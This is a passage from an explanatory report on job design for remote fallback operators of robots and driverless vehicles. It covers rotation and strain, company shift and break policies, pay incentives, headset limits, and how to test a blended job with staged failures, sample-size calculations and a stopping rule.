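Waiting for alerts is physically light work, so a fallback operator who rotates into data collection will probably have more aches than before. Rotation is physically easier for someone who would otherwise record demonstrations all day, like the Encord pilot who pours coffee for up to eight hours. If the recordings are that repetitive, the fallback operator may find data collection as boring as waiting for alerts.

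Rotation also can't rest a part of the body that every task uses. Mlekus and Maier describe a workplace where people worked above shoulder height and made repetitive hand movements both before and after their employer introduced rotation. *Assessing the efficacy of a job rotation*, the plan for a workplace study, notes that the benefit should depend on how much the tasks differ, but studies rarely measure that difference. It also cites recent work suggesting that rotation can increase the overall risk of injury.

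The following table is a rough judgement of what each duty demands, assuming that robots announce their own failures.

| Duty | Eyes | Hands and arms | Attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting for alerts | Light | Light | Light |
| Recording demonstrations | Heavy | Heavy | Heavy |
| Watching a robot and correcting it | Heavy | Moderate | Heavy |
| Fleet administration | Moderate | Light | Moderate |
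| Resetting objects beside the robots | Light | Varied, on foot | Moderate |

Switching from demonstrations to corrections gives operators' hands some relief, but their eyes and attention work just as hard. Resetting objects is a much better change because operators can stand up and look at things at different distances. Zhai and colleagues kept resetting separate from teleoperation, but an employer worried about strain has a reason to let people swap between the two, as long as nobody counts the person resetting objects as available for fallback duty.

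If operators have to notice failures themselves, waiting puts a heavy load on their vision and attention. Rotating them between monitoring and corrections would then give them practice but little rest.

### Shifts and breaks at seven companies

Senator Markey asked the driverless-vehicle companies about hours and fatigue. Four described their shifts.

| Company | Shift | Breaks |
|---|---|---|
| Aurora | 12 hours, day or night, three or four days a week | Lunch and others, away from the workstation |
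| May Mobility | 8 hours 15 minutes, including breaks | 10 minutes per 75 worked, plus a 30-minute lunch |
| Tesla | Typically 7.5 hours in the seat, at most five days in a row | Two of 15 minutes, plus a 30-minute lunch |
| Waymo | Typically 9 hours, such as 5 am to 2 pm | Agents log out when they need a break |

Zoox says that its staff take regular breaks, and Nuro has a fatigue programme, but neither gives shift lengths. Motional's letter doesn't discuss either subject. No company gives error rates by hour of the shift, which would show whether the twelfth hour at Aurora is riskier than the second. These staff mostly advise vehicles, so their hours don't show that people could teleoperate safely for as long.

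The companies also differ in how easily a tired person can stop. At Waymo, an agent who logs out leaves the pool immediately, and the system gives her tasks to someone else. Tesla's staff need a team leader's approval for extra breaks. They don't have to continue if they report fatigue, but Steakley also writes that "drowsy or fatigued driving" leads to immediate removal from duty and possibly dismissal. An operator who isn't sure how tired she is may therefore keep quiet. May Mobility calls its fatigue measures non-disciplinary, and Aurora promises not to retaliate against anyone who reports fatigue.

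### Pay that makes breaks expensive

None of the letters describes paying staff by output. Waymo measures correctness and handling time, according to McNamara, and Motional measures how long staff take to connect and resolve a request. In a blended job, an employer might add a bonus for recordings, which would give staff a reason to keep recording when a request comes in.

If an operator makes 30 recordings an hour and earns a 50-cent bonus for each, a ten-minute break costs her $2.50 and a three-minute request for help costs her 75 cents. With five requests an hour, she loses $3.75, nearly a fifth of her $20 hourly wage. The bonus gives her a reason to skip breaks and, like a quota, to put recordings ahead of alerts. A flat hourly rate with paid breaks removes both incentives.

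Overtime can cause similar trouble even without a bonus. One proposal from the Oxford interviews was to legally require companies to track operators' hours, so that nobody is overworked or encouraged to work long hours for extra pay. In a blended job, the employer should count teleoperation separately from waiting, because an eight-hour shift could include one hour of teleoperation or six.

### How long to stay hands-on

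The evidence for limiting full days in a headset is fairly good, because researchers measured sickness, eye strain and workload over whole working days. But the studies involved office work and don't establish a safe number of hours.

Limits on remote driving come from drivers' experience. Most drivers in the Oxford survey never drove for more than two hours at a time, and they preferred one hour. Eleven of the 16 said breaks usually came once an hour and lasted 10 to 15 minutes. One driver recommended no more than three two-hour sessions a day. These are sensible starting points, but Hardin and colleagues say researchers still need to test the best interval between breaks.

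Shorter limits for headsets are rules of thumb. An employer could start with 20-minute sessions and lengthen them for people who have no symptoms. Between recordings, operators could rate their sickness from 0 to 10, as on the Fast Motion Sickness scale that *Slide to Report* describes. Anyone who feels sick should stop immediately and not take over a robot until the sickness passes, and operators who can't tolerate headsets should have screen-based work instead.

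The sample rota needs a change to meet these limits. It includes 4 hours 40 minutes of demonstrations and corrections in an eight-hour shift, below the six-hour maximum that one driver recommended for driving. But operators go 110 minutes between breaks, because they move straight from corrections to fallback duty and then to demonstrations. Replacing the last ten minutes of corrections with a second break would reduce the longest stretch to 80 minutes. Each operator would do 80 minutes of corrections per shift instead of two hours, and the number of people available for emergencies wouldn't change.

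## Testing whether a blended job works

An employer that adopts the revised rota still has to test whether the rota keeps operators alert and skilled. Real emergencies are usually too rare to show this quickly, so the employer will have to stage failures and score how operators handle them. It should decide which abilities to score before the trial starts, because a blended job can improve one ability and do nothing for another.

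### What to score

| Measure | How to take it | What it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Failures noticed | Share of staged failures on which the operator acts before a deadline | Alertness |
| Time to first correct action | Seconds from the start of the failure to the first command that helps | Alertness and diagnosis |
| Quality of the first minute of control | Collisions, wrong turns and unnecessary stops | Manual skill |
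| Correct diagnosis | Whether she names the cause before she sees the software's explanation | Diagnosis |
| Needless interventions | Takeovers of robots that would have recovered by themselves | Whether she is just stepping in more often |

The clock should run until the first correct action, since a fast wrong move can make things worse.

The time left when the operator takes over also matters. In *Predicting takeover response to silent automated vehicle failures*, Mole, Pekkanen and colleagues (2020) had people supervise a simulated self-driving car that sometimes began to drift without warning. When a driver took over, the researchers recorded how many seconds remained before the car would have left the road. A reaction time that is safe in a slow drift can be too slow in a fast one. For a delivery robot on a crossing, the equivalent measure is the time left before the traffic gets a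 green light. Mole and colleagues also argue for studying the whole spread of responses, because a change that barely moves the average can make the slowest responses much slower.

Tests should score the first minute separately because surprise can still slow people's thinking after they have begun to act. *Relationships Between Pilots’ Startle and Surprise Responses and Information-Processing Performance* found that pilots who were more startled by simulated in-flight events were also slower at a second task that used sounds. A robot company could use this method in a simulator, but a second task would distract operators during real work.

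### Why hours and ratings aren't enough

Hours at the controls show how much practice the employer has paid for, but not whether it included anything difficult.

Operators' reports of engagement are also a poor substitute for measuring performance. Griffiths and colleagues had their students rate how engaged they were. Across the whole sample, the ratings didn't predict whether a student would resolve a conflict that the software had missed, or how quickly. Students with the more automated version were about 3.4 seconds faster for each additional point of engagement on a ten-point scale. So the ratings may contain some information, but an employer couldn't use them to show that a blended job works.

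Eye tracking is more objective, but it has a similar limitation. Zhou and colleagues point out that it can't by itself show why someone's attention moved. An operator may look at a robot because she suspects a fault or because a dog has walked past it.

### Timing interventions against planned failures

*Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (Jiang, Sikka and colleagues, 2026) shows how to time an intervention and check whether it helped. In the study, 27 staff and PhD students from CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, and Monash University supervised a simulated robot exploring four tunnels. In each tunnel, the robot got into difficulty at a planned point. Participants could intervene once, by placing a waypoint for it to drive to.

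All participants watched the same recording of the robot until they intervened, so differences in timing came from them. The researchers timed each intervention relative to a point ten seconds after the robot got stuck. They then ran the simulation forward from each waypoint and compared the area the robot explored with the area it would have explored without intervention.

Novices intervened earliest, so they would have scored best on a test of speed. But the robot didn't explore significantly more after their help than it did alone. It explored more after help from people with intermediate or substantial experience, who tended to give it longer to recover on its own. In one tunnel, the robot did better alone than with human help because it had no serious trouble until near the end.

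Confidence did not rise steadily with experience either. Novices rated their confidence at 7.0 out of 10, the intermediate group at 4.2 and experienced participants at 6.8, although eight of the 27 people gave incomplete answers.

Only five participants were experienced. The analysis also appears to treat the 108 interventions as if 108 different people had made them, which would make the differences look more certain than they are. The method is still useful for a robot company with a good simulator, because the company can simulate what would have happened if the operator had not stepped in and see whether the intervention was needless.

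### Counting needed and needless interventions separately

Bogg and Birrell (2026), in *Do Not Adjust Your Set!*, report another result from the Coventry simulation, in which monitors called a remote driver when a vehicle needed help. The border of a vehicle's video normally turned amber after the vehicle had stood still for ten seconds. In each session, they left out this alert for one vehicle's final stop. Half of these stops involved a problem meant to prompt a call, and the rest were harmless.

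People called for help more often without the alert, whether or not the vehicle needed it, although the researchers had expected them to miss more problems. The alert reduced needless interventions, as the paper's title says, but it also reduced some that the researchers wanted. It seems to have made people less willing to act, but no better at telling a fault from a long stop.

A blended job could easily have the same effect. A busy operator may leave robots alone more often, and a company that counted only needless interventions would think her judgement had improved. If it counted only failures noticed, an operator who took over every stationary robot would get a perfect score. The company has to report both, which requires staging harmless stops as well as failures. The harmless stops should last as long as the failures, because the participants in Coventry became much more likely to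 intervene the longer a vehicle stood still.

Most people did what the vehicle's text message suggested. They intervened 92% of the time when it asked for help and left the vehicle alone 94% of the time when it didn't. A staged failure that comes with a request therefore mostly tests whether operators answer requests. To test whether they notice failures that the vehicle doesn't report, the company has to stage some without a message.

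The stops without an alert always came last in a vehicle's video, so tiredness or impatience may have caused some of the extra calls. A trial of a blended job can avoid this problem by varying when its staged failures occur.

### Separating practice from being occupied

If operators in a blended job do better than operators who only wait, the company won't know whether they benefited from the practice or just from being occupied. The 1996 experiment on returning control left the same question open. A third group that gets the same amount of practice, but outside fallback duty, can help answer it.

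| Group | Six hours of fallback duty | Last 90 minutes, off call |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting | Waits for requests | Desk work |
| Equal practice | Waits for requests | Routine teleoperation |
| Blended | Waits, with 90 minutes of the same teleoperation spread through the duty | Desk work |

All three groups work the same hours. If the equal-practice group does better than the waiting group, practice helped. The difference between the blended and equal-practice groups shows the effect of being occupied while on call, including any delay from having to leave the routine work. Practice comes after fallback duty so that it can't serve as a warm-up. (Spreading practice out may also help people learn, so the comparison isn't perfect.)

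If the equal-practice group does best, the company should schedule practice separately and let on-call operators wait without other work. If only the blended group improves, the benefit comes from being occupied, and cheaper work might do as well. A company with enough staff could test this by adding a fourth group that answers emails while on call.

The company should sort operators by experience, then assign them to groups at random. If it lets them choose, the most enthusiastic will probably volunteer for the hands-on work and make it look better than it is.

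### Staging the failures

Airports have long staged rare events during live work. Their X-ray machines sometimes add a stored image of a gun or bomb to the picture of a passenger's bag, and record whether the security officer spots it. Under EU rules, many airports retrain officers who spot too few. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, asked 51 officers at one airport to rate 600 of these pictures. After the researchers corrected for how they had chosen the pictures, 34% looked unrealistic in some way. The figure was 65% when the threat lay among loose items in a tray, but only 8% when it was in a bag.

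Officers tested with fake threats may learn to spot the fakes instead of real threats, and robot operators could similarly learn to recognize staged failures. The best protection is to replay real failures from the company's own logs through the normal software, with the usual video quality and delay. After each replay, the company can ask the operator whether she had guessed that it was staged.

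Staging failures also makes them more common and therefore easier to notice. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* cites an artificial baggage-screening task in which people missed four times as many targets when the share of bags containing one fell from 50% to 1%. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* explains that people become less willing to report a target when targets are rare, so they also raise fewer false alarms. A trial with ten silent failures per shift would therefore probably understate how often operators miss such failures in ordinary work. One a week is more realistic, though the trial will take longer.

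All groups should get the same number of staged failures, because the failures themselves may keep people alert. If the waiting group improves as much as the others, staged failures may be enough without routine work.

Failures should occur at unpredictable times, including some in the last hour of duty. In the blended group, some should occur in the middle of routine work, or the trial will miss any loss of performance from switching tasks. The type of failure should vary too. Mole and colleagues repeated four failures six times each to measure how much each driver's responses varied, and mixed in 24 others so that drivers couldn't learn what to expect.

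A staged failure must never delay help for a real robot, so the system should cancel it if a real request is waiting. Operators should know that staged failures happen, but not when.

### How many trials

Suppose operators who only wait miss 20% of takeovers, and the company hopes that a blended job will cut this to 10%. It wants an 80% chance of detecting such a fall if it is real, and accepts a 5% risk of finding a difference when there is none. The number of trials needed in each group is

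$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two miss rates. With 0.2 and 0.1, that is 7.84 × 0.25 ÷ 0.01, or about 200 trials per group.

Real emergencies are too rare for this test, which needs 400 across two groups. If 20 operators each face two a year, collecting that many would take ten years, and by then the company would have different robots and mostly different staff.

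Even if operators miss none of 60 staged failures, their true miss rate could be about 5%, because operators with that miss rate would catch all 60 about one time in 20.

The figure of 200 holds only if every trial is independent. Repeated trials on one person aren't, because someone who misses one failure is more likely than others to miss the next. *Improving dependability in robotized bolting operations* (2025) is an extreme case, in which a single experienced operator carried out all 20 manual trials. Those trials are very weak evidence of how other operators would perform.

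The usual correction multiplies the number of trials by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the number of trials per person and ρ is the share of the variation that lies between people. In the experiment by Griffiths and colleagues, differences between students accounted for about 37% of the variation in whether they resolved a missed conflict. The share could be lower among trained operators, so this table also gives the result for 20%.

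| Staged failures per person | People per group if ρ is 20% | People per group if ρ is 37% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 200 |
| 5 | 72 | 100 |
| 10 | 56 | 87 |
| 20 | 48 | 81 |

Testing each person more often soon stops reducing the number of people needed. Even with unlimited tests per person, the company would need 40 people per group at 20%, or 74 at 37%. With ten failures per operator, the three-group trial would need at least 168 operators, so several companies might have to run it together.

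Separating the effect of practice from the effect of being occupied takes even more trials. If each accounts for half of the improvement, the equal-practice group would miss 15% of takeovers, and distinguishing 15% from 20% takes about 900 independent trials per group. Measuring response times can require fewer people because they provide more information than hits and misses. Detecting the 12-second difference that Griffiths and colleagues found between their two versions of automation would take about 75 people per group, if each person faced six failures.

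A company with only 20 operators can have each of them work under all three arrangements in a random order. Comparing each operator's results across arrangements removes most of the effect of differences between people, so ten staged failures per person under each arrangement would be enough to detect a fall from 20% to 10%. This works for alertness, which probably doesn't carry over from one month to the next, but it works badly for skill, because operators who have just finished a month of practice keep what they learned during their month of waiting.

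### Signs that the job is going wrong

A company doesn't need a full trial to spot some problems. It can find them in its logs and in a few staged failures.

| What goes wrong | Sign |
|---|---|
| Routine work slows responses | Operators take longer to help when a failure interrupts a task than when it arrives between tasks |
| Quotas displace duty | Operators tend to answer just after they finish a recording, and output rises while robots wait longer |
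| Operators practise only easy tasks | Routine work gets faster, but operators handle unfamiliar failures no better |
| The benefit wears off | The gap between the blended and waiting groups shrinks after a few weeks |

Some slowing is unavoidable, so the company needs to act only when robots wait longer than is safe. It should then remove the slowest tasks from fallback duty before abandoning the blended job.

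If operators often answer emergency calls in the few seconds after saving a recording, they are finishing the recording task first. Removing the recording quota for two weeks would show whether the quota is the cause.

The problem of practising only on easy tasks is harder to detect because operators are still improving at something. *How prepared is your pilot to deal with an emergency?* (2015) describes a study in which 18 Boeing 747 pilots responded correctly to every emergency that matched their training. When the same emergencies appeared in unfamiliar ways, the pilots often struggled or made critical errors. *Effects of unexpected event urgency and flight scenario familiarity on pilot trainees* also found that trainees flew better in familiar single-engine scenarios than in twin-engine ones, though the twin-engine scenarios were also more complex. At least a third of the staged failures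 should therefore be kinds the operators haven't practised. If operators improve only on the kinds they have practised, the routine work needs harder cases.

A new job is interesting at first, so a two-week trial will probably overstate its benefits. The company should compare the groups with each other in weeks 1, 4, 8 and 12, rather than comparing the blended group only with its own starting point, because new software or quieter streets could change everyone's results. If the benefit came mostly from novelty, new kinds of routine work might restore it, but the company would have to keep finding them.

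### A stopping rule

The company should write down in advance what results would make it stop using the blended job. Otherwise, a manager who favors it can explain away each bad week.

Suppose 20 operators do the blended job, each faces one staged failure a week, and the company accepts that 5% of responses will come too late to keep the robot safe. It could suspend routine work during fallback duty whenever four or more of the week's 20 responses are late. If the true rate is 5%, this happens in fewer than 2% of weeks. If the true rate is 20%, the company has about an 83% chance of suspending routine work within two weeks. Over a 12-week trial, the company has roughly a one-in-six chance of doing so when the job meets the standard, but it would lose only some routine work while it investigates.

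The company should also stop the routine work if, even once, a robot hurts or nearly hurts someone while an operator is finishing another task. It should do the same if operators report a marked rise in workload or sickness that persists after it shortens their sessions.

The company should wait until week 12 to judge the trial, even if early results are good. A manager who checks every week and stops as soon as the blended group is ahead will often mistake luck for a benefit. If the blended job hasn't improved the ability it was meant to protect by week 12, the company should drop or redesign the job.

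If the routine work pays for itself, the company may want to keep the job even if it doesn't benefit operators, as long as it does no harm. To be reasonably sure that misses haven't risen from 10% to 15%, the company would need about 450 independent trials per group, more than twice as many as it needs to detect a fall from 20% to 10%. A small company won't run that many trials in 12 weeks, so it should keep the weekly staged failures and the rule for late responses for as long as the job exists.
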